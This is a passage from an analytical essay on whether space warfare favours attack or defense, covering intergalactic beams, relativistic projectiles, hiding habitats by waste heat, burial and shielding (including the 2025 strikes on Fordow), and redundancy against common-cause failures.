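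*Colder Wars*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues the opposite, that space favors whoever strikes first. An attacker can approach from any direction, and a moon or asteroid thrown at a large fraction of light speed would arrive shortly after the light from its launch. However, the essay assumes that the targets live on planets, and it relies on planets and stars moving predictably. Its argument is strong for people who stay on planets, which is a reason for them to move to habitats that can change course.

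### A war between two galaxies

Beren Millidge's 2025 analysis covers the case with the longest lag, an imagined war between a civilization in the Milky Way and another in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each uses the energy output of its whole galaxy (Kardashev type III), and neither can break the known laws of physics.

Beams can defeat anything on a predictable path, such as planets, Dyson spheres and machinery around the black hole at a galaxy's center. Anything that moves at random is harder to hit, because the attacker's information is five million years old when the beam lands. Millidge therefore advises the defender to draw the hydrogen out of its stars and distribute it among billions of mobile habitats, which would burn it in fusion reactors as they wandered the galaxy. Wiblin quotes him as saying that attacking such a civilization would be "like trying to punch holes in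 a fog."

Some of the numbers in this account are wrong. The attacker is assumed to concentrate 10^35 watts, the output of about 250 million suns, on one target. Breaking the Earth apart takes about 2×10^32 joules, which this beam would deliver in two thousandths of a second, rather than the microseconds Wiblin gives, following Millidge. The Earth would still be destroyed.

The second error concerns focus. Diffraction, the spreading that light undergoes because it is a wave, sets a minimum width for any beam:

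w = 2.44 λL/D

Here w is the width of the spot, λ the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of a round transmitter. The formula follows from one in *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016), a NASA-funded study of laser-driven spacecraft. Millidge describes transmitters thousands of kilometres across focusing on spots a few hundred kilometres wide. By this formula, a transmitter focusing near-infrared light on a 300-kilometre spot at Andromeda's distance would have to be about 2×10^11 metres wide, more than the distance from the Earth to the sun.

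The anonymous review *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* identifies this mistake but overcorrects. It gives the requirement as 10^14 to 10^15 metres in one place and 100 to 1,000 times the Earth's distance from the sun in another, and neither figure follows from its own formula. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), a blog article, goes further and concludes that diffraction makes beams ineffective between galaxies. It calculates that a transmitter one kilometre wide would light a spot about three light-years across, but its formula actually gives a spot a thousand times narrower, with light a million times more intense.

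Diffraction hardly protects a planet, even from a laser as far away as Andromeda. At that distance, a transmitter only 1,000 kilometres wide would spread its light over a spot some 60 million kilometres across. If it emitted 10^35 watts, the Earth would still intercept enough to evaporate the oceans in about a second. A real transmitter would have to be much wider to avoid melting. If every square metre could handle 10 million watts, a laser with the output of one sun would need to be about 7 million kilometres wide, which is wide enough to focus its light from Andromeda onto a spot smaller than the Earth.

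The review also objects that lasers scattered across a galaxy could never synchronize in time to work as one instrument, but they would not have to. Each star's laser could aim at the same planet separately. Their owners would only need to agree on a target and a date, which they could do hundreds of thousands of years in advance.

The corrected figures support Millidge's claim about predictable orbits and show why his habitats cannot stay near stars. Even if a habitat circles its star erratically, the attacker knows where the star will be. A beam wide enough to cover the entire planetary system out to the distance of Neptune would still be 160 times as intense as it needs to be to boil rock, and would vaporize the shield of NASA's wheel in half a minute. At that rate, attacking each of the Milky Way's roughly 100 billion stars in turn would take about 90,000 years, much less than the lag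 of five million years.

Habitats are much safer from beams away from stars. One that changed its speed by 10 metres a second might be anywhere in a disc a third of a light-year across, and the beam spread over that disc would be about nine times as bright as sunlight. That could still overheat a dark habitat, but a change of 100 metres a second would reduce the beam to a tenth of the brightness of sunlight. Random motion therefore protects habitats from beams at this distance, provided that they have left their stars and change speed by somewhat more than 10 metres a second.

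Millidge accepts that the advantage is weaker inside a single galaxy. The attacker's information may be only years or centuries old instead of millions of years, so the same change of speed produces a far smaller disc of possible positions. If the attacker were at the nearest star, a habitat would have to change its speed by about 1.1 kilometres a second, more than a hundred times a sprinter's pace, to make the attacker spread one sun's output as thin as ordinary sunlight.

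### Projectiles that can follow

A relativistic projectile can correct its aim on the way, and the light delay between it and its target shrinks as it approaches, so Millidge considers projectiles, not beams, the right weapon against mobile habitats. But projectiles travel slower than light, so the defender may see them coming and deflect them. If the launch is visible, a projectile fired from Andromeda at 90 percent of light speed would give the defender nearly 280,000 years' warning, while one fired from the nearest star at the same speed would give less than six months.

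It is easier for a projectile to follow a habitat than for the habitat to dodge it. If the projectile can see the habitat throughout its flight, it needs a sideways speed of about 19 metres a second to follow a change of 10 metres a second in the habitat's velocity, however far away it is when the habitat turns. The projectile needs the extra speed because light from the habitat takes time to reach it. A one-kilogram projectile needs a few grams of fuel for this, while a ten-million-tonne habitat needs thousands of tonnes to make the turn. Waiting until the last moment does not help the habitat much, because a change of 10 metres a second in the final 100 seconds moves it by less than its own radius.

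An attacker has difficulty seeing a moving habitat early enough to correct a projectile's course. If the habitat is 2.65 million kilometres from where the attacker expected it, and the projectile's thrusters can give it a sideways speed of one kilometre a second, it has to start correcting about a month before impact. At 90 percent of light speed, the projectile is then 4,800 times as far from the habitat as the Earth is from the sun. At that range, a telescope with a square metre of mirror would collect roughly one infrared photon every 30 seconds from a habitat two kilometres wide. This may be enough to work with, but no one-kilogram projectile could carry the telescope. At a tenth of light speed, the projectile would be much closer a month before impact, and the same mirror would collect nearly three photons a second, but the defender would have far longer to respond.

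Each kilogram added to a projectile increases the energy the attacker needs to launch it. The exchange ratio of 0.016 for NASA's wheel assumed a one-kilogram projectile at a tenth of light speed. If a telescope, thrusters and fuel brought the projectile to a tonne, the ratio would rise to 16 and the defender would come out well ahead, at least in energy. The attacker might avoid this by sending one large telescope to guide a cloud of small projectiles, but the telescope would give the defender an obvious target.

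The telescope also has to survive the trip. Sandberg notes that a dust grain hitting a craft near the speed of light explodes like a small nuclear weapon, and that astronomers do not know how much coarser gravel lies between the stars. At 90 percent of light speed, a grain weighing a thousandth of a gram carries the energy of 28 tons of TNT. A solid slug may survive some of these impacts, but a homing weapon's sensors have to face forward, into the dust. Sandberg concedes that a missile with good information might still catch a moving target. He says he has tried to work out what the ultimate missile would be but has not managed it yet.

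### Waste heat

To hide from both beams and projectiles, a habitat would have to deal with its own heat. All the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, and in a vacuum the only way to shed heat for long is to radiate it. A larger radiator can run cooler, which shifts the glow to longer wavelengths, but it gives off the same number of watts. Dispersal doesn't reduce the total either. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* argues, against Millidge, that a billion scattered habitats using as much energy as one large city give off as much heat as the city.

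Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, developed a method of searching for alien civilizations by their waste heat. They assume only that energy is conserved, that the laws of thermodynamics hold and that nothing travels much faster than light. A civilization that used a good part of its galaxy's starlight would make the galaxy glow in the infrared. Stars drift and mix over time, so its settlements would spread out and the glow would be smooth, whereas natural dust tends to gather in clumps and discs. An attacker could learn from such a glow that a civilization exists and how much energy it uses, but not where any one habitat is.

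Present searches can detect only very large users of energy. In the second *Project Hephaistos* paper, Suazo and colleagues (2024) compared the light of about five million stars with models of partial Dyson spheres and found seven small red stars with unexplained excess infrared. The excess was large, between 7 and 17 percent of each star's light, but hard to interpret because the WISE space telescope, which supplied the infrared data, blurs together objects within several arcseconds of each other (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

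*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) checked nine candidates against older images and radio surveys. Two showed significant contamination by objects behind them and three more showed weaker signs, leaving four that looked clean. In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) observed two of those four with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases the extra infrared came from a distant galaxy that appeared about one arcsecond from the star.

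A swarm of habitats would be far fainter than anything these astronomers were looking for. A billion habitats, each with a radius of one kilometre and as far from their star as the Earth is from the sun, would intercept about one part in 90 million of its light. That is six million times less than the weakest of the seven candidates appeared to intercept, and about a tenth of what the dust in our own inner solar system intercepts. Even if such a swarm orbited one of the nearest stars, nobody on Earth could detect it by its heat.

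An attacker with better telescopes could do more, but distance makes single habitats very dim. One of these habitats would absorb about 4 billion watts of sunlight and re-radiate it as heat. At the nearest star, a square metre of mirror would collect roughly one photon of that heat a day, and fixing the habitat's position to within a kilometre would take an array of telescopes nearly half a million kilometres wide. At Andromeda's distance, the same square metre would collect about one photon every billion years. A galaxy-scale civilization could build mirrors large enough to overcome this, but it would need a great many of them to track billions of habitats.

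Hiding a habitat within one planetary system is nearly hopeless. A habitat two kilometres wide near the Earth's orbit would be as warm and as bright in the infrared as an asteroid of that size, and astronomers have found more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre. The habitat could hide its heat from one known enemy by pointing a cold shield at it and radiating the other way, but an observer anywhere else would see the habitat clearly.

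The danger of being seen depends on the weapon. A distant attacker may have tracked a habitat for centuries and still not know where it will be when a beam arrives, so a visible habitat can escape a beam by moving. A homing projectile does not depend on a forecast, because it can steer by the heat that a working habitat gives off until impact.

### Cold backups

A store with nobody awake in it could avoid this problem. It might hold frozen embryos, seeds, machines and records, or switched-off digital minds, and it would use almost no power. Sunlight would still warm it, though, so switching everything off is not enough by itself. At the Earth's distance from the sun, it would settle at around 5 degrees Celsius and shine as brightly as a working solar-powered habitat of the same size.

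A dormant store would also have to be far away to stay hidden. At a thousand times the Earth's distance from the sun, a store two kilometres wide would cool to about 9 degrees above absolute zero and radiate about 4,000 watts, roughly what two electric kettles use. A habitat there with 10,000 people and a one-gigawatt reactor would radiate over 200,000 times more. A projectile that must detect a sunlit habitat a month before impact in order to hit it would not receive an equally strong signal from the cold store until 44 minutes before impact, when it could shift its path by only about 2,600 kilometres.

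An attacker who watched the store travel outward would not need to see it again, because a cold object that never fires its engines follows a predictable path. To hide, the store has to change course after the last moment when anyone could be watching, but the burn itself may be visible. Gwern writes that academic telescopes could already spot something like the Space Shuttle maneuvering slightly as far away as the asteroid belt. A gentle push would be harder to notice, and a velocity change of only 10 metres a second would move the store by about twice the Earth's distance from the sun in a thousand years.

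The backup store also needs a signal that tells it when to wake. *Colder Wars* describes a military version, in which a fleet lies silent in deep space, like missile submarines, and listens for a regular broadcast from home. If the broadcast stops, the fleet sets off to retaliate. A backup store could listen in the same way and start rebuilding when the broadcast stops, since a receiver uses little power and does not give away its position. But a broken transmitter would also wake the store, even though there might have been no war, and an attacker who captured the transmitter could keep the store asleep by continuing the broadcast.

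## Hardening: what burial and shielding can and cannot stop

People in a habitat that cannot dodge an attack may still survive a hit if the habitat is hard enough. A layer of rock, ice or metal can absorb radiation, withstand the shock of a nearby explosion, and keep people away from whatever strikes the surface, though it does not do all of these equally well.

Radiation is the easiest to stop. According to figures in *Long-Term Prospects* (Ćirković and Vukotić, 2016), a study of how to survive exploding stars, every 19 centimetres of granite cuts gamma rays of one million electronvolts to a tenth. The shield of NASA's wheel, equal to about 1.7 metres of granite, would weaken them by a factor of several hundred million, not counting rays that scatter on the way through.

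Shielding therefore greatly shortens the reach of a bomb in space. A one-megaton bomb that gave off 1 percent of its energy as penetrating radiation would kill an unshielded crew from about 80 kilometres away. It would have to explode within about 90 metres to boil through the wheel's shield, although the shock of its flash might crack the structure from about a kilometre away.

### Breaking an asteroid

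Direct impact is much harder to stop. Suppose people live inside a rocky asteroid 100 kilometres across, with a density of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre. Its binding energy, calculated with the formula used earlier for the Earth, is about 9×10^20 joules. A projectile at half the speed of light (γ ≈ 1.155) carries 1.4×10^16 joules per kilogram, so 63 tonnes would carry enough energy to pull the asteroid apart completely.

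Most of that energy would go into heat instead. Benz and Asphaug (1999), in *Catastrophic disruptions revisited*, ran 480 computer simulations of impacts on rock and ice to find the energy at which the largest remaining piece has half the original mass. That threshold is about 150 times the binding energy for this asteroid, according to their formula for rock struck at 5 kilometres a second. They also found that a small, fast projectile does less damage than a large, slow one with the same energy, because it delivers less momentum. Leinhardt and Stewart (2011), in *Collisions Between Gravity-Dominated Bodies*, found that momentum almost entirely determines whether a body breaks up.

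Half the speed of light is 30,000 times the highest impact speed Benz and Asphaug simulated, so the result depends on how the energy threshold changes with speed. In the usual scaling rule, the threshold grows as U^(2−3μ), where U is the impact speed and μ lies between 1/3 (only momentum matters) and 2/3 (only energy matters). *Main Belt Asteroid Histories* (2020) gives 0.55 as the standard value of μ for solid rock.

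| Assumption | Energy needed (joules) | Projectile at half light speed |
|---|---|---|
| All the energy goes into separating the pieces | 9×10^20 | 63 tonnes |
| Energy alone matters (μ = 2/3) | 1.4×10^23 | 9,700 tonnes |
| Standard value for solid rock (μ = 0.55) | 5×10^24 | 360,000 tonnes |
| Momentum alone matters (μ = 1/3) | 4×10^27 | 300 million tonnes |

The bottom row is almost certainly too high, because an impact this fast turns rock into vapor, and the escaping vapor pushes on the rest of the asteroid. The third row is more plausible, at about twelve times the energy of the Chicxulub impact. Breaking up this one asteroid could therefore take more energy than killing most of the life on a planet, though the sun gives off the energy needed to break it up in about a hundredth of a second.

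A weapon would probably need less energy to kill the inhabitants than to scatter the asteroid. According to *Main Belt Asteroid Histories*, scattering a body this large takes about ten times as much energy as shattering it. At energies between the two, gravity pulls the fragments back into a heap, with the settlement crushed inside.

Small asteroids offer much less protection. For one a kilometre across, Benz and Asphaug's formula gives a disruption threshold of 4.5×10^14 joules, the energy of a one-kilogram projectile at a tenth of light speed. If μ is 0.55, the attacker needs about twenty kilograms at that speed. Benz and Asphaug also found that the weakest bodies, per kilogram, are between 100 and 200 metres in radius. Smaller bodies are stronger because they have fewer cracks, and larger ones because they have more gravity.

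The structure of the rock also matters. *Lessons learned from NASA's DART impact about disrupting rubble-pile asteroids* (2024) reports that small, loose rubble piles with few boulders break up much more easily than solid bodies. Benz and Asphaug had suspected the opposite, because loose rubble absorbs a shock poorly and passes little of it on. The 2024 simulations covered only bodies up to about 100 metres in radius, so both could be right at different sizes.

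### How deep a weapon reaches

Even a very fast projectile does not penetrate far into rock. Gaite (2017), in *Penetration of fast projectiles into resistant media*, discusses the physicist George Gamow's rule that a fast projectile penetrates to about its own length multiplied by the ratio of its density to the target's. The depth depends more on the projectile's shape than on its speed, which hardly matters. By this rule, a 63-tonne ball of iron, 2.5 metres wide, would penetrate about ten metres of rock. The rule holds only up to about 10 kilometres a second, but a faster projectile must still transfer its momentum to the rock in its path.

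The projectile then explodes near the surface, and people deep below have to survive the crater and the shock. The 104-kiloton Sedan test dug a crater 100 metres deep. If depth grows with the cube root of the energy, a crater ten times as deep takes a thousand times the energy. This estimate overstates the depth an attacker could reach, because it ignores gravity and because the Sedan bomb was buried at a good depth for digging.

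The depth people can reach depends on the body. At the center of the 100-kilometre asteroid, the rock pressure is only about 14 atmospheres, the same as 50 metres down on Earth. Ten kilometres under the moon's surface, the pressure is the same as miners encounter less than two kilometres down on Earth. The deepest mines on Earth go down about four kilometres, where the rock is already hotter than 60 degrees Celsius.

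| Settlement | Depth | Least energy to destroy it (joules) | Projectile at half light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center of a 1 km asteroid | 500 m | 4.5×10^14 (the asteroid breaks up) | 32 grams |
| Center of a 100 km asteroid | 50 km | 5×10^22 | 3,900 tonnes |
| The moon | 10 km | 4×10^20 | 31 tonnes |
| The Earth | 4 km | 3×10^19 | 2 tonnes |

A planet's binding energy does little to protect a settlement inside it, because an attacker only has to dig down to the settlement. The 100-kilometre asteroid protects its inhabitants better because they can live at its centre. A planet does have a large area for hiding bunkers. An attacker who didn't know their locations would need about 2.7 million craters to dig up the whole Earth to a depth of four kilometres. That would take at least 7×10^25 joules, about 180 times the energy of the Chicxulub impact.

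A beam can keep cutting for as long as it has power. At 10 million watts per square metre, the threshold used earlier for boiling rock, it would remove about 43 metres a day and take more than three years to reach the center of the 100-kilometre asteroid. The sun's whole output, focused on an Earth-sized spot, would be 300,000 times as intense. Vapor from the rock would get in the way, but without it the beam could reach the center in less than six minutes.

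Millidge thinks a fixed site could in theory be shielded against the combined output of a galaxy, but that this would take solar masses of material and a cooling system spanning several times the Earth's distance from the sun. That may be optimistic. A beam of 10^35 watts would deliver enough energy to vaporize a solar mass of loosely spread rock in a little over three minutes. The vapor would still absorb some of the light, but the defender would have to hold it in place.

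### Why accuracy defeated stronger silos

Missile silos are the best-studied case of hardening against an intelligent enemy. A silo is a concrete shaft with a heavy lid, and engineers rate its hardness by the blast pressure it can survive. The standard formula for the chance that one warhead destroys it is

P = 1 − 0.5^((r/C)²)

Here r is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and C is the median miss distance, so half of the warheads land within C of the silo. For very hard targets, the lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's energy and shrinks with the cube root of the silo's hardness. Making a silo eight times as hard therefore halves r, but the attacker can cancel this by halving C.

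The table compares a silo that the warhead can destroy from 300 metres away with one eight times as hard.

| Median miss distance | Kill chance, ordinary silo | Kill chance, silo eight times as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 6% | 2% |
| 500 m | 22% | 6% |
| 250 m | 63% | 22% |
| 100 m | 99.8% | 79% |

Hardening worked well while missiles missed by a kilometre. Guidance then improved, and offsetting a tenfold gain in accuracy would have required silos a thousand times as hard. Stronger concrete could not solve this, since a silo inside the crater is lost however strong it is. The Air Force therefore planned to hide MX missiles among thousands of shelters.

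The formula matters less in space, because a vacuum carries no blast wave and most near misses do no damage. But a homing projectile's miss distance is smaller than the habitat it targets, so hardening helps only if the habitat can survive a direct hit.

### Strikes on buried sites in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, American bombers attacked Fordow, a uranium-enrichment plant inside a mountain in Iran, with the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound (nearly 14-tonne) bomb. *The US Strike on Iran's Nuclear Sites*, from the Stanford research center CISAC, reports estimates that the plant lies 80 to 90 metres underground. The bomb was designed to penetrate about 60 metres (200 feet) before exploding, according to Reader Supported News' *What Satellite Images Reveal About the US Bombing of Iran's Nuclear Sites*. That would have left at least 20 metres of rock between the explosion and the plant.

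The bombers aimed at weak points. Albright and Faragasso, in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, compared satellite images with captured plans of the plant. Twelve bombs had made two groups of three holes, one at the ventilation shaft and the other above the end of the hall that held the uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Iran had put up a small service building at the second spot in 2009 and covered it with earth. *Why Last Year's Bunker-Buster Success May Not Be Repeated At Pickaxe* (Lerner, 2026) summarizes an account by General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, in which the first bomb knocked the concrete cap off a shaft and the others flew down it.

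Other buried sites had similar weaknesses. Albright and Faragasso think the loss of electricity at Natanz, a larger enrichment plant, probably damaged the underground centrifuges, in addition to anything the bombs did. At Isfahan, the attackers collapsed all four entrances to a tunnel complex. A habitat inside an asteroid would need docks, antennas and above all heat radiators on its surface. An attacker who destroyed the radiators could overheat the inhabitants without reaching them.

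Burial also made the damage hard to assess. An early American intelligence estimate of the damage leaked within days, but its writers had marked it "low confidence", according to BBC's *Damaged or destroyed*. Decker Eveleth, an imagery specialist quoted by ThePrint, said that the Fordow hall was too deep for satellite pictures to show what had happened inside. By September, Albright's institute had concluded from international inspectors' reports that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at the three sites, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). But in August 2026, five months into a second bombing campaign, Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing.

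Iran has meanwhile dug deeper at Pickaxe Mountain, a complex near Natanz that escaped the 2025 strikes. PBS's *What to know about Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* cites an estimated depth of 80 to 100 metres, and Lerner gives 80 to 145 metres of rock overhead. Lerner also notes that its builders could route ventilation through bends and baffles so that no bomb could fall straight in. A report by the think tank CSIS, quoted by Financial News (2026), called the site a "granite fortress" that even the GBU-57 would struggle to destroy, though bombing might disable it for a time. Experts quoted by DW disagree about whether the largest bombs could reach the halls.

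The attacker is adapting too. The Pentagon has hurried to test bombs that may go deeper, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026). On the defending side, satellite images described in *Construction Of Iran's "Eagle 44" Underground Airbase Hasn't Stopped Despite War* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) show crews clearing wreckage and building again at an airbase with underground hangars.

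Strong protection can undermine dispersal by tempting people to put too much in one place. Albright and Faragasso say trucks seen at Fordow before the raid may have been bringing in sensitive equipment because Iran thought the mountain was invulnerable. An analyst quoted by DW expects Iran to gather its future enrichment work at a single well-protected site, most likely Pickaxe Mountain.

### Shielding swarms

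Ćirković and Vukotić ask how a civilization slightly more advanced than ours could survive a nearby supernova or a gamma-ray burst, a brief and even more powerful explosion that sends out narrow jets. They find that underground shelters would be inadequate. The gamma rays last less than 100 seconds, but fast particles called cosmic rays may keep arriving for months or years, and it may take about three kilometres of rock to reduce them to below 1 percent of their original strength. A large population could hardly stay that deep for so long. The explosion would also destroy much of the ozone layer, which shelters can't protect, and would leave stations and mines elsewhere in the solar system exposed.

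The objection about ozone applies only to planets, because people in sealed habitats already make their own air. But the cosmic rays would still get through a few metres of shielding.

Ćirković and Vukotić propose to block the radiation before it reaches the Earth. Engineers would break up an icy body in the Kuiper Belt, the region beyond Neptune, and spread the pieces into a swarm between the Earth and the star. They would charge the ice particles and steer them with electric fields, helped by tiny machines scattered among them. To cut gamma rays to a tenth of their intensity over a disc twice as wide as the Earth, they would need an icy body 25 to 34 kilometres in radius, depending on the energy of the rays. Spread evenly over that disc, the largest body would form a sheet of ice 32 centimetres thick. Smaller swarms could protect single habitats.

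They remark in passing that a civilization that had not given up war could also use the swarms against "long-range radiation and particle weaponry". The swarms would offer little protection against a star-powered laser. Vaporizing the planetary swarm would take about 5×10^23 joules, which the sun gives off in roughly a thousandth of a second. A laser at the rock-boiling threshold would burn through it in about a minute and a half.

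The swarm might do better against relativistic projectiles, which Ćirković and Vukotić do not discuss. The 3,600-tonne projectile from the first table, crossing the swarm at 90 percent of light speed, would hit about 23 tonnes of ice. The impact would release far more energy than is needed to vaporize the projectile. The remains would take six hours to travel from the Kuiper Belt to the Earth. Even if they spread sideways at only a kilometre a second, they would form a cloud more than three times as wide as the planet, and most of it would miss. Real vapor would spread much faster.

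This defense would be easier to defeat with a deliberate attack than with a supernova. Ćirković and Vukotić call precise prediction essential, because the builders must know when the explosion will come and from which direction. An attacker would not announce the date, and could fire from another side or send one projectile to clear a path for the next. Ćirković and Vukotić also acknowledge that a shield in the Kuiper Belt would need fuel to keep moving so that it stays between the Earth and a distant star. A permanent defense would need swarms on every side.

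### When hardening helps dispersal

Hardening is most useful when it makes attacks on a whole area require too much energy. Sweeping a beam over the whole inner solar system takes three months of a star's output if the habitats have shields like that of NASA's wheel, and about eleven years of output if each has 100 metres of rock around it. A milder attack, which shines extra light on the whole region, would take centuries to warm people through that much rock if the habitats could still get rid of their own heat.

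The same rock gives much less protection against a weapon aimed at a known position. A one-kilogram projectile at a tenth of light speed has slightly more energy than the Sedan bomb. It would explode closer to the surface, but might still dig through most of a 100-metre layer. A few heavier projectiles would get all the way through. Attacking a billion habitats this way would still take billions of times less energy than the sweep. Hardening therefore forces the attacker to find and hit habitats one at a time. Whether that raises the exchange ratio above one depends on how well the habitats move and hide.

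Thick shields make habitats harder to move. A habitat two kilometres wide with a 100-metre shell of rock would weigh nearly three billion tonnes, about 280 times as much as NASA's wheel, and would need proportionally more fuel for the same change of speed. People could manage this against a distant attacker, because they would only have to change course every few years, but not against an enemy in their own planetary system. A billion such shells would also use up roughly the whole mass of the asteroid belt.

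## Redundancy: when many habitats fail together

Moving, hiding or burying a habitat lowers the chance that an attack destroys it. Premise 4 is that losses are also independent, meaning that the destruction of one habitat does not make the destruction of another more likely. Redundancy relies on this because a spare is useless if the same event destroys both it and the original.

Engineers have learned not to rely on the number of spares alone. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors. After the tsunami of March 2011, only one, which was cooled by air instead of seawater, could still supply power. The water had flooded the others, their cooling pumps or the electrical panels they fed.

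### The common-cause model

Suppose an attack has a chance c of triggering a common cause that destroys every habitat. If it does not, each of the N habitats still has a chance p of destruction, independent of the others. The chance of losing them all is

c + (1 − c)p^N

The table uses p = 0.5 and c = 0.01.

| Habitats | Chance that separate losses destroy all | Total chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|
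| 1 | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 billion | practically zero | 1% |

From about seven habitats on, the common cause is the larger danger, so going from ten habitats to a billion lowers the chance that none survive only from 1.1 to 1 percent. Heavier attacks raise the number of habitats worth having, but not enormously. If each habitat has a 99 percent chance of destruction and the common cause has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, the common cause becomes the larger danger at about 1,400 habitats. With the 10,000 habitats in the example for premise 4, that common cause raises the chance that none survive from practically zero to one in a million.

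A common cause of failure can also be a shared weakness, such as the hidden MX missiles' reliance on simulators. Similarly, if habitats that dodge at random all choose their course changes with the same random-number program, an attacker who works out the program could predict where every one of them will be.

The remedy is to vary the designs. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding a fatal flaw in any one habitat design. If a billion habitats share one design, c is 10 percent. If they use four unrelated designs, the attacker has to find four flaws, and c falls to one in 10,000. Adding more habitats of the same design would leave c unchanged, or raise it if more independent groups gained the means to cause a disaster.

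### Surviving and recovering

In the model, the civilization is saved if one habitat survives, but that habitat might last only until something breaks that its people cannot replace. Recovery requires enough people or digital minds, factories that can make whatever the survivors use, the knowledge to run those factories, and enough spare parts to last until the factories are working.

The smallest self-sufficient group is the smallest collection of people, machines and habitats that can maintain itself and build new habitats without outside supplies. In the model, N should count these groups instead of single habitats. If a hundred habitats must work together to make everything they need, a million habitats form at most 10,000 groups, and each group fails if it loses an essential member.

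Nobody knows how small such a group could be. A cold backup store could supply people and records cheaply, but industry would be harder to supply. On Earth, only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that factories use to print the most advanced chips, and it depends on thousands of suppliers.

Trade can turn thousands of habitats into one system that fails as a whole. In the earlier example, an attack leaves about 100 of 10,000 habitats, and the civilization is safe if each survivor can support itself. But suppose life depends on 20 goods and each habitat makes only one, so each good has 500 makers. The chance that at least one good loses all its makers is then 12 percent. With 100 vital goods and 100 makers of each, the attack wipes out every maker of about 37 goods, and the chance that every good keeps a maker is less than one in 10^19. The same number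 of habitats survive the attack, but most or all may die later from shortages. Stockpiles would give them time to learn the missing trades, provided they had the instructions and tools.

Readers of Matthew Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), an essay defending settlement as protection, disagreed about how independent a colony needs to be. One pointed out that surviving on another world would probably require technology at least as advanced as ours, and that colonists might rely on the Earth for manufactured goods for some time. Another replied that a dependent colony could still help if it outlasted a nuclear winter or a pandemic and its people then returned to Earth. This would not work after an attack that evaporated the oceans, because the Earth would no longer be habitable.

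Recovery also takes time. If the number of habitats grew by 3 percent a year, 100 surviving habitats would need about 156 years to become 10,000 again. If an attacker destroyed 99 percent of the habitats once a century, their number would not fully recover between attacks, and the fourth attack would leave fewer than one habitat on average.

### Dangers that spread by themselves

Premise 1 relies on energy thinning out as it spreads, but things that copy themselves do not weaken this way. A computer virus that has traveled ten light-years can do as much damage as the original, and each habitat it infects can send it on to others.

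*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), by Jordan Stone, then a PhD student, lists ten dangers that might end a civilization however many star systems it occupied. Stone made personal guesses at the chance that each danger is possible and the chance that it would be fatal if it happened. The guesses were 100 and 75 percent for self-replicating machines, 100 and 80 percent for superintelligent AI, and 50 and 100 percent for vacuum decay, a possible collapse of empty space into a different state. Stone gave most of the speculative physics on the list, including time travel, the same 10 percent chance of being possible.

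The table covers three of Stone's dangers and three that are better known. Isolation here means refusing visitors, goods and messages, and diversity means that habitats differ in equipment, inhabitants or culture.

| Danger | Does distance help? | Does isolation help? | Does diversity help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | Only by delaying it | Yes | Yes |
| Engineered disease | Yes | Yes | Partly |
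| Persuasive ideas | Only by delaying them | Yes, if people keep it up | Partly |
| Self-replicating weapons | It gives time to prepare | No | A little |
| Hostile superintelligence | It gives time to prepare | Against messages, but not machines | A little |
| Vacuum decay | Only across billions of light-years | No | No |

### Software, disease and ideas

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Their owners had installed the software to protect themselves. A deliberate attack on software that every habitat used for air, power or navigation could be far worse, and could cross the diameter of the Earth's orbit in 17 minutes.

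Digital minds would be especially exposed to simultaneous failure. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, suggests that a weapon against a civilization of machine intelligences could be comparatively easy to build, because designed software is likely to vary less than evolved organisms. A habitat can protect itself by refusing all outside code, but it must then find and repair its own flaws.

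Diversity is less helpful for systems that guard against rare disasters. Forethought's essay *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting a superintelligent guardian in every settled star system to stop its inhabitants from causing galaxy-wide harm. One bug could endanger every settlement if all the guardians were identical, but using many designs would increase the chance that at least one was flawed and let a disaster through.

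Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. With ten unrelated designs, the chance that all are flawed is one in 10^20, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to almost 10 percent. Ten designs are therefore much better than one for life-support software, where the civilization survives if any design works, but worse for the guardians if a single failure can destroy everyone.

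Distance reduces the danger of engineered disease more than any other danger. Sotos models a planet where many people could each release a civilization-ending disease. The median time until somebody does is about 0.7/(E × P) years, where E is the number of people with the means and P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. As a stand-in for E, he counted the roughly 180,000 authors who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. The median would be about 39 years if each had a one in ten million chance per year of releasing such a disease, and about 390 years if the chance were one in 100 million.

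The model assumes that no release fails, and having written five papers is weak evidence that someone could build such a weapon, so the result is closer to a warning than a forecast. Sotos treats each planet as a separate civilization with its own E and P, because he thinks it too strict to assume that one attack would kill them all. If ten worlds each had an independent 50% chance of dying out in a given century, the chance that all ten would die out is about one in a thousand.

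Separate habitats could approach this degree of independence. They share no air, and travelers infected with most known diseases would fall ill during a voyage of several months. The inhabitants could also quarantine newcomers. An attacker might get around these defenses by using a disease that stays hidden for years, as HIV can, or by releasing a disease in many habitats at once. A mixture of biological people and digital minds would help, since no single virus can infect both and an attacker would have to design a separate attack on each.

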